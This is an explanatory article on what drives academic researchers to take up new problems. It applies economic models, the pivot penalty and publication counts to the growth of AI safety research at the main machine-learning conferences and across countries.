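# What determines whether academic researchers take up a new safety problem

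## How do academic researchers choose their problems, and how can that choice be studied?

Topic choice is a researcher's decision about which problem to work on next. University researchers have more freedom in this choice than most employees, though money, reputation, job rules and available tools limit it. Nobody can simply order professors to study a new hazard, so academic work on it grows through uptake, which is when researchers start working on a problem they did not work on before. Analysts usually measure uptake by counting papers or authors.

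AI safety, a recent case, is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, though its boundaries differ between datasets. One part of it, alignment, concerns making AI systems pursue what people intend. Economists and sociologists were studying topic choice, often in biomedicine or physics, long before AI safety became an academic subject, so much of what can be said about AI researchers' choices is inferred from other sciences.

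### The academic career

A research career usually starts with a doctorate, which takes several years of supervised work and ends in a thesis. Many graduates then take postdoctoral positions, which are fixed-term research jobs under a senior scientist. In the United States and similar systems, the next step is the tenure track. An assistant professor has about six years to build a record, and the university then either grants tenure, which gives strong protection against dismissal, or ends the appointment.

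Professors in most sciences pay for students and equipment with grants, which they win by sending proposals to a funder. Other researchers judge the proposals, as they judge papers before publication, in a process called peer review. Researchers cite earlier papers they found useful, and committees that hire, promote or fund people treat citation counts as a rough measure of influence. In computer science, the papers that matter most for reputation go to conferences rather than journals. The three main conferences in machine learning, the branch behind current AI systems, are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each decides on submissions within a few months and relies largely on reviewers who already publish in the field.

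Academic researchers have little freedom to choose a topic at the start of their careers and gain more later. In *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), on the blog 4gravitons, a former physicist who became a journalist writes that postdoctoral applicants look for positions where they are qualified enough and may have useful contacts, with interest in the specific topic a distant third. In the European Union, doctoral students often apply for a project that someone else has already defined. According to an essay in Physics World, most new researchers accept an adviser's suggestion, and the first project often determines the course of a career. These are personal accounts, but interviews support them. In a dissertation on how doctoral students select topics, Xia found that advisers seemed more directly involved in the choice in the natural sciences than in the social sciences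 or humanities.

An assistant professor is formally free to study anything, but needs results before the tenure decision. Tenured professors have the most freedom, although they still need grants and have limited time. Professors at about 150 large US research institutions spend on average 39% of their working time on research, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). A professor can also enter a topic by giving it to a new student, who has little existing expertise to lose. In *Off the beaten path*, Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022) followed 734 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium from 1992 to 2001. Those who worked with doctoral students, had larger co-author networks or held senior ranks were more likely to enter new fields.

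A topic can therefore gain people most easily through new students and new posts. The *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the Computing Research Association's (CRA) survey of North American departments, reports that computing departments expected to hire roughly 11.5% more assistant professors in the following year. The supply of new students looks less promising. CRA also reports that new doctoral enrolments in computer science peaked in 2021 and that enrolment in computing doctorates is cooling, even though applications have risen steeply.

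### A decision rule

For someone who does have a choice, a simple rule captures most of what matters. A researcher enters a new topic when

R(new) + M(new) + I(new) > R(present) + M(present) + I(present) + C.

R is expected recognition, M is resources such as money, jobs, data and computing power, and I is the researcher's interest, including any belief that the problem is important. C is the switching cost, meaning the time, expertise, reputation or output the researcher loses by moving to a new problem. All these quantities are the researcher's own estimates, and recognition has to be discounted for the chance that the project fails.

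Few researchers make this calculation explicitly. Kelchtermans and colleagues, who describe the trade-off more fully, suppose that scientists weigh the factors "implicitly or deliberately". In their account, a new field offers a better chance of a big success and some protection if the old field is exhausted, but it also carries a higher risk of failure. Both the risk and the possible reward increase the further the new field is from the researcher's expertise.

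There is evidence that C matters. Gautheron (2023) found that how much high-energy physicists would have to learn affected where they moved their effort. Papers also tend to have less impact the further their authors have moved from earlier work, a pattern known as the pivot penalty. However, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that during the shift to deep learning, the method behind most current AI, researchers who persisted with their old topics received fewer citations than others who published on the same topic in the same year and at the same venue. That is a correlation, and the researchers who adapted may have differed in other ways.

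A lever is something that a funder, university, conference, company or government can change to influence which topics researchers choose. Grants raise M, as do targeted calls, which are funding competitions limited to a topic the funder names. Prizes, respected venues and eminent colleagues raise R. Rules for hiring, tenure and peer review affect how much that recognition helps a researcher's career. Shared data, software and access to models raise M and can also lower C. Arguments about a problem's importance affect I.

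The rule also suggests why efforts to draw researchers to a new problem can have less effect than hoped. A grant may do little to attract an assistant professor whose tenure committee will discount the resulting papers. The people who respond most readily to new funding are often those who were already close to entering the field, or who can relabel work they would have done anyway to fit the funded topic.

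### Why new problems present a coordination problem

The rewards of working on a new topic depend heavily on who else joins, while those of an established topic stay roughly the same whether or not one more person does. Early entrants to a new topic may face reviewers who do not know the problem, few readers who could cite them, and no departments advertising jobs in it. Many researchers might enter if others did, but they may all stay out.

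Besancenot and Vranceanu (2014), in *Fear of novelty*, model the choice to adopt a new idea as a game in which scholars adopt it only if they believe a critical mass of peers will do the same. Each scholar has only imprecise information about the idea's true potential. The model produces a threshold effect, with long periods in which new ideas fail, followed by abrupt change. A new idea's chance of success depends on the rewards of staying with the old approach, the size of the critical mass and how well scholars can judge the idea.

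Michael Mandler, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, reaches a related result in a different way in *Maximizing the value of science* (2011). In his model, scientists choose one project each, in sequence, knowing everything their predecessors found. Success in a field makes the next project there look promising, while an untried field has a lower expected value, so everyone chooses the best existing field. Because they all have the same information, they are not imitating better-informed colleagues, and each makes the right choice for themselves. But they ignore the benefit of trying a new field to later scientists, who can exploit it if it turns out well and abandon it if it does not.

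In the simplest version, all projects within a field have the same value. Let v be the value of the best existing field, x the unknown value of a new one (zero on average) and N the number of scientists still to come. Starting the new field is better for science as a whole when

N × E[max(x − v, 0)] > v.

The left-hand side is the followers' total expected gain, and the right-hand side is what the pioneer gives up. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and v is 0.5. The new field then has a one-in-four chance of beating the old one, by 0.25 on average when it does, so each follower's expected gain is 0.0625. The gamble is worth taking for science if there are more than eight followers, but it is never worth taking for a pioneer who cares only about the value of their own project.

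Mandler shows that herding can persist even though founders earn citations from everyone who follows them. A founder collects citations only if the new field is good enough to attract followers, whereas someone who joins a popular field with b branches can expect about one in b of the later scientists to build on their branch. Herding therefore persists whenever the chance that the new field beats the old is at most 1/b. In the example above, that chance is a quarter, so scientists stay in the old field if it has four branches or fewer. With many more branches, the incentive reverses, and scientists seeking citations may start too many fields. Peer review also hinders new fields, because the first paper in a field builds on no earlier work there, so a referee who hopes to be cited gains nothing by approving it.

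*A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) also models how popular topics attract researchers. In one example, two-thirds of researchers would do their most valuable work on topic X and the rest on topic Y, and half of all researchers seek citations. As a result, 75% write on X. A citation-seeker with a better idea for Y pursues it only if it is worth more than three times their idea for X.

*Research cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) gives a more hopeful answer under different assumptions. In its model, scientists divide their effort between improving old fields and inventing new ones, and concern for reputation tends to favour innovation, sometimes to the point of fads. So theory alone does not settle whether the pursuit of recognition keeps researchers out of a new safety problem or draws them in. It probably keeps them out while the problem is obscure and draws them in once it is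 fashionable. If so, an intervention that brings in the first few dozen people could have a lasting effect that the same intervention would not have later. This is an inference from the models, and nobody has measured the effect for a new safety problem.

### What scientists do and what they say

The best-known measurement of the rewards for caution and risk comes from biomedical chemistry. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (preprint 2013, journal version 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that had appeared in the same article. They could then see whether each new article repeated a known link, made a new one between known chemicals, or introduced a chemical new to the network.

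Repeats of known links made up 85.8% of the links in articles from 1983 to 2008. That share hardly changed, even though the number of untried links rose from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00 and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who wants only citations would therefore do at least as well with a new-link project if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a repeat, and with a new-chemical project if it is at least 65% as likely. Foster and colleagues think real success rates are lower than that, which would make repeats the better choice, but they could not check because failed projects don't produce articles.

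Scientists still took more risks than this reasoning predicts. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry had pursued novel strategies more often than their peers, and Foster and colleagues conclude that some scientists gamble for exceptional recognition. Studying an untried pair of chemicals is a much smaller departure than moving into AI safety, so the percentages do not apply to that move, but researchers considering it probably face the same tension between a steady record and a large success. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) suggest why institutions struggle to remove this tension. Funders cannot observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky a project was. Rewarding results to encourage effort also discourages projects that may produce none.

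The wider literature is scattered across several disciplines. *Research topic choice*, a review by Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025) in *Quantitative Science Studies*, brings together economic and sociological theory, studies of large publication datasets, and surveys and interviews. A recurring dispute is whether scientists choose topics to maximise their rewards or are guided by their social surroundings, identities and earlier choices. Xiang and colleagues identify three open questions: which barriers stop people from entering or switching topics and how large their effects are, why some topics bring greater rewards, and why scientists' reported motives differ from their observed behaviour.

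The motives researchers report may differ from what determines their choice of problem. In *Policies to increase the social value of science and the scientist satisfaction*, Harvard bioscientists rated what drives most basic researchers in their field, giving curiosity an average of 4.24 out of 5, prestige 3.43 and money 2.42. Respondents to an international survey, *Increasing both the public health potential of basic research*, also placed prestige and money low among their own motives. Respondents in *The culture of scientific research* likewise put knowledge, benefit to society and curiosity first, but 94% thought competition for funding was very strong. People may understate motives that sound selfish. Curiosity may also bring them into science while funding determines which of several interesting problems they can afford to study.

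*What's worth knowing* (2025) compares the actual distribution of economics research across subject categories with the distribution that surveyed economists said they would prefer. Their preferences varied widely, but majorities typically agreed on the direction of change. In an earlier version of the survey, Falk concluded that the field does not work on what economists collectively prefer, and reported that the average respondent wanted riskier and more disruptive research. These findings could reflect a coordination problem, or economists wanting somebody else to take the risks.

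### Separating causes from coincidences

Publication records show which problems researchers worked on but give little evidence of why. Surveys provide some of the missing information. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) covers professors' earnings, attitudes to risk and use of time, but leaves out the staff scientists and part-time faculty who also do research. Neither kind of source shows what would have happened without a given intervention.

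If papers on a safety problem rise from 100 a year to 300 after a foundation starts to fund it, the grant programme may still have achieved nothing. The whole field may have tripled in size, or the foundation may have picked the problem because it was already growing. Some authors may only have relabelled their work. An outside event, such as the release of a striking new AI product, may also have moved both researchers and the foundation to take up the problem.

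A matched comparison tries to estimate what would have happened otherwise by comparing affected people or topics with similar unaffected ones. In a hypothetical example, 50 computer scientists receive grants to study deception by AI models, and an analyst pairs each with an unfunded colleague of the same career age, specialism and citation record. Three years later, 30 of the funded researchers and 18 of the unfunded ones have published on deception, so the estimated effect is 12 extra entrants. That may be too high, because people who apply for such a grant are probably already more interested in deception, an interest that publication records don't show. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would make a better comparison group.

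Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose one country opens a targeted call and its yearly output on the topic rises from 10 papers to 30, while output in a neighbour without a call rises from 20 to 28. The estimated effect is the first country's gain of 20 papers minus the second's gain of 8, or 12 papers. This assumes that both countries would have gained the same number of papers without the call. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the first country would have reached 14 papers without the call, and the estimate becomes 16. Analysts usually check how closely the two groups moved together before the call. This check can make the assumption more or less believable, but it can't prove it.

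Both designs give wrong estimates if the lever also affects the comparison group. A funding call that draws researchers away from that group lowers its count and makes the effect look larger than it is. The timing of a rise can also mislead. In Olszewski's model, researchers switch as soon as they expect a breakthrough, and more papers may appear then than when the breakthrough happens. Similarly, a rise that begins before a funding call opens could still be a response to the call if researchers had heard about it in advance.

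## How much academic research on AI safety is there, and who does it?

The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. Such counts involve judgement because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). Analysts have to pick the safety papers out of a much larger literature, and they differ widely on which papers count. Most also count university and company researchers together, so estimating the academic share requires other evidence.

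### Safety papers at the main conferences

The LessWrong analysis covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. AI safety here means work on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment. The model also scored how central safety was to each safety paper.

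| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of this rise. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. More than 90% of the 2,328 safety papers date from 2024 or later, and the largest jump in share came between 2023 and 2024. The count does not yet include NeurIPS 2026, which will raise the number of papers for the year but probably won't change the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

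Titles and abstracts show how researchers chose to present their work, so part of the rise could come from relabelling. The analysts did not measure how much. They also did not score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly.

The conference count also leaves out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review or without it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another LessWrong post, describes a database of close to 4,000 papers. A former quantitative trader built it by starting from about 350 safety papers, gathering roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and having Anthropic's model Claude pick out those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The conference count has 2,319 papers from 2020 onwards, but the two use different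 definitions, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the conference count misses.

A separate count shows a very similar trend. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the main three, others in machine learning and language processing, and three on AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), with the share jumping from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024. The two counts are not fully independent, since they share many papers and both relied on DeepSeek models. However, Silva also ran a sample through a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the safety and ethics set, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of its main goals.

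### Which safety problems the papers address

The LessWrong analysis gives each safety paper one main subject.

| Subject | What researchers study | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to pursue what people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keeping systems working on inputs meant to make them fail | 298 |
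| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Defences against harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 |
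| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its operators | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to respond | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait, in order to study it | 5 |
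| Biorisk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

The four largest subjects make up 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring started from almost nothing. Control, model organisms and AI welfare have 16 papers between them.

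Silva's count is just as lopsided. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of its 2,182 safety papers, and only two papers are about control. The counts for small subjects depend on how the classifier defined each category. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, while the LessWrong analysis found 55. The LessWrong data also cover 2019 and part of 2026, which may explain some of the difference, but Silva also had a separate category for more general evaluations of harm. The single-digit counts are therefore good evidence that a subject is rare at these conferences, but not of exactly how rare. They also don't cover preprints and reports, where some of the missing work may be.

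### How much of the growth had a known backer

The LessWrong analysts also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They then used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed connection.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had known backing. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text the analysts could retrieve did. Papers without known backing rose from 4 to 804, accounting for 800 of the 945 additional papers, or about 85%. Nine papers are a weak baseline for a trend, but the share with known backing also fell in the rounded totals for the whole period, from about a third of safety papers before 2026 to 16% in 2026.

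The number of backed papers is a lower bound because the search could find only organisations on the list and checked only the first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements. It could easily miss thanks to a mentor in an appendix. The analysts estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and 45 papers from ICML 2026 were unavailable. If the true number for 2026 is therefore 167, and all 45 unavailable papers had backing too, 79% of the growth would still have come from elsewhere. That share would fall to half only if the search had missed about two-thirds of the backed papers in 2026.

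Some kinds of help don't show up in a paper. A doctoral student may have taken a course that a foundation paid for, or chosen the topic because earlier backed papers had made it respectable. On the other hand, some researchers with backing would have written the same papers without it. The 85% therefore describes where the additional papers came from and does not measure what the backers achieved.

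It also does not measure academic growth. Among the tracked organisations, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, led 46, although the classifier assigned papers to it liberally, and Google DeepMind led 42. Papers without known backing may include work from companies that were not on the list. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so these three leading AI companies together appear on at most a tenth of the safety papers found. Among philanthropic funders, the foundation Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, and the next largest in 10.

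### What a broader definition does to the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts tens of thousands of AI safety articles. Its definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, is deliberately broad. It covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes work on alignment, robustness to noisy data, explanations of a system's decisions, unwanted bias and even user training, but leaves out most privacy research and theoretical arguments about ethics. A study of whether a medical scanner's software still works in a different hospital could count under this definition, but would probably not count in the LessWrong analysis.

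ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that there were about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, still around 2%, even though the annual number of safety articles had grown by 312% over the period. To identify safety articles, staff at Georgetown labelled a sample by hand, and ETO used keywords and other simple rules to label many more. ETO then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its collection. It acknowledges that the classifier produces false positives.

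ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024. The country counts and percentages in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 safety articles in total. The equivalent figures for AI as a whole imply about 1.85 million, so safety's share is now roughly 3%. The table below compares safety output with all AI output in the six countries that published the most safety articles.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
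|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% |

The United States publishes the most safety research, and safety makes up about three times as large a share of AI research there as in China. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all six countries, and it grew fastest in India and China. The American share of safety articles was 40% in ETO's first estimate, 30% in its second and 21% in the current data. Some of that fall may come from better records, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' affiliations. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's output is probably higher than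 the table shows.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including the main three. The number of papers in its security and safety category grew about fourfold, from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, whereas the LessWrong count for the main three conferences rose more than eightyfold over the same years. Responsible AI as a whole, which also covers fairness, privacy and transparency, has stayed at about 8% of papers at the large conferences since 2019.

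AI safety research has grown rapidly under a narrow definition, but only about as fast as AI research overall, or somewhat faster, under a broad one. These results are compatible because the counts have different starting points. Researchers were already writing about robustness, bias and security in 2019, so the broad counts start high. The narrow count starts close to zero because few people were then publishing on advanced AI systems and misalignment. The narrow count is more useful for judging whether researchers take up a new problem, though it may include many who already worked on related problems, such as specialists in adversarial robustness who began to attack language models.

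The country figures also depend on the source. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025 for the United States, and rose from 322 to 812 for China. Stanford HAI considers this reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. But researchers rarely change topics that quickly, and American output seems unlikely to have halved in a year when the total grew by 19%. A change in how papers were matched to countries could also explain the reversal.

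### University and company research

Academics write most AI papers, so they probably write most safety papers too. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) sorted AI preprints by their authors' employers. It could identify affiliations for about 23,300 of the 33,061 preprints from 2024. Academics alone wrote 64% of those 23,300, companies alone wrote 8%, and the two wrote the remaining 28% together. The 29% of all preprints with unknown affiliations could change these proportions.

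ETO's ranking of organisations, which uses its broad definition of safety, also shows academic institutions publishing more than companies. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Google and Microsoft are the only companies in the top ten. The ten most productive companies together appear on at most 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the total. But Google's articles average 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

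The most direct comparison of university and company research is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), from the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A language model classified 1,178 of them as being about safety and reliability, including research on products already in use. Of these, 795 came from the universities and 383 from the companies.

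Strauss and colleagues then credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies', although the universities produced more safety papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities.

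Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Companies and universities both did little research on some practical risks. A keyword search found 53 university papers and 8 company papers on misinformation and related abuses such as phishing, and 16 university papers and 6 company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion.

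These six universities are among the strongest in computer science, so the 12% figure may not hold for academia in general. The company totals are incomplete because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. Publication counts also understate company research in particular, since companies can leave results unpublished.

### Authors, and the divide between safety and ethics

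Counts of people vary as much as counts of papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) found about 620 full-time-equivalent technical staff at AI safety organisations. Counting authors gives a much larger number because it includes professors and students who write a single safety paper alongside other work.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms associated with AI safety or AI ethics. A language model checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Based on these terms, 2,874 of the papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Their definition of safety is broader than the one in the LessWrong analysis and includes robustness and explainability. They do not separate academics from company researchers.

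Of the 20,690 authors, 9,634 had written only about safety, but only 22% of all authors had more than one paper in the collection. Some of the others were probably students or recent entrants who will write more, and the collection lacks papers from ICML and NeurIPS 2025. Even so, much of the apparent uptake may come from people who contributed once, so a rise in papers could overstate how many researchers have moved into safety for the long term.

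Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the co-authorship network, since the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels. About half of the authors in the network had also used the vocabulary of both fields in their papers. One paper that mentioned both was enough to count, but the boundary is clearly easier to cross in print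 than the 83.1% figure implies.

In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, compared with about two-thirds of ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

Ethics researchers already study harm from AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found common concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This overlap suggests that some ethics researchers would have relatively little to learn before working on safety. Co-authorship records cannot show whether ethics researchers stay away from safety because they know few people in the field or because they disagree with its priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of the safety papers from the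 websites of selected laboratories and researchers, so their collection cannot show how much of the field is academic.

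## What does it cost a researcher to change topic, and can money offset it?

Researchers who change topic usually get fewer citations. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) is the largest measurement of this effect, comparing 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 with their authors' earlier work. Fewer citations are only one disadvantage of switching, but databases record citations for almost every researcher.

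### How to measure a pivot

A pivot is a move away from one's earlier research. Hill and colleagues measure its size from reference lists, on the assumption that the journals a paper cites show what knowledge it draws on. They count how often the researcher's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, and then make the same count for the new paper. Each set of counts forms a vector, which is just a list of numbers in a fixed order. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1 if they contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives the pivot size:

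pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the vector for the earlier papers and b is the vector for the new one. Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results gives a · b. The length of a vector, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose an economist cites only three journals.

| Journal | Citations in earlier papers (a) | Citations in the new paper (b) | Product |
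|---|---|---|---|
| Economics journal | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics journal | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| Machine-learning journal | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The products add to 450, and the two vectors have lengths of 50 and 25. The similarity is therefore 450 / (50 × 25) = 0.36, and the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the new paper had cited the economics journal 20 times and the statistics journal 15 times, the proportions would match the earlier work and the pivot size would be 0. If it had cited only the machine-learning journal, the pivot size would be 1. When a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the pivot size across them.

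Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had isolated other coronaviruses and bat viruses moved only 0.18 to work on isolating the new virus. One who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines moved 0.51 to study a COVID-19 vaccine. A third, who had built mathematical models of urban crime, moved 0.95 to write about forecasting the spread of the disease.

The measure detects a change in the journals a researcher cites, which is not quite the same as a change of problem. A researcher who applies familiar methods to a new hazard may cite mostly familiar journals and get a low score. Someone who merely relabels existing work will probably also get a low score, which is an advantage for studying uptake.

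### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues mainly count hit papers, those among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots became hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average paper in the same field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and the relationship grew steeper over time in most of them.

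Researchers who change topic are also more likely to end up with a paper that no journal publishes. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that those with the largest pivots were 35% less likely to be published than those with the smallest. If the same were true of research in general, a project with a very large pivot would have about a 1.4% chance of becoming a hit, rather than 2.2%.

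These comparisons partly reflect differences between people, since researchers who pivot often may write less-cited papers whatever they work on. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher, using papers from 2005 to 2010 whose authors had published repeatedly in the same journal. Across the whole sample, a pivot of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a 7.5 percentage point lower chance of a hit. The difference was 4.1 points among papers by the same researcher and 3.1 points among papers by the same researcher in the same journal, so weaker journals explain only about a quarter of the loss within a career.

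Most moves are also much smaller than a pivot from 0 to 1. When researchers switch between broad fields, such as from physics to biology, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues compare different researchers and associate that increase with a 40% lower chance of a hit. Comparisons within each researcher's own work imply a smaller drop in that chance, about 0.8 percentage points, which is probably not enough on its own to deter someone who believes strongly in a new problem.

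Career stage makes little clear difference to the penalty for changing topic. The penalty appears both among researchers in their first three years of publishing and among those with more than ten. It grows slightly with experience in one comparison and looks larger for beginners in another, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell which group faces the larger penalty. It also appears in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and whether or not a paper acknowledges a grant. Grants mostly accompany small pivots, and the share of papers that acknowledge one falls steadily as pivots get larger.

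Other studies also suggest that researchers benefit from staying in one specialty. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared researchers with themselves over time and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with about 25% more citations per paper. This citation advantage shrank as careers went on but did not disappear. The effect on output is less consistent. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than their peers in roughly the first 12 years of their careers, but more than their peers later on.

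### Objections to the measurement

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of an earlier version of the pivot study. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports that the evaluator praised the study's data and broad applicability but thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. The evaluator also suggested that the penalty might reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer, and that counting journals rather than fields might distort the measure.

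The published study has evidence on most of these points. The penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition could explain it only if recognition took more than a decade. The penalty also remains when they measure pivots using 154 fields instead of journals, although pivots then look much smaller and only 5% of papers score above 0.5. A researcher's high-pivot papers also do worse than their other papers in the same journal. Changes in journals' preferences cannot easily explain that gap, though they could still affect which papers are accepted.

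The objection that the study misses some benefits of changing topic is harder to answer, because Hill and colleagues mostly count citations to the new paper itself. A statistician who moves into AI safety may write a little-cited first paper, but learn enough to write better ones later or introduce a method that others use. The hit rate does not capture those benefits. Practical use does not seem to make up for the lost citations, since patents also cite high-pivot papers less often. But a funder who wants more people working on a neglected hazard could reasonably accept a citation penalty that would deter an individual researcher.

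### When a retraction forces researchers to move

Researchers who choose to change topic may differ from those who stay in ways that comparing work within each person's career doesn't reveal. For example, someone might move because their old project failed. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper because of serious error or misconduct. A retraction makes a line of research less reliable for everyone building on it, including people who had no part in the error or misconduct.

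They started from 13,455 retracted papers and identified researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. They matched these researchers on publication record with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how the two groups diverged after the retraction.

| Affected researchers | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in chance of a hit |
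|---|---|---|---|
| Cited the retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 percentage points |
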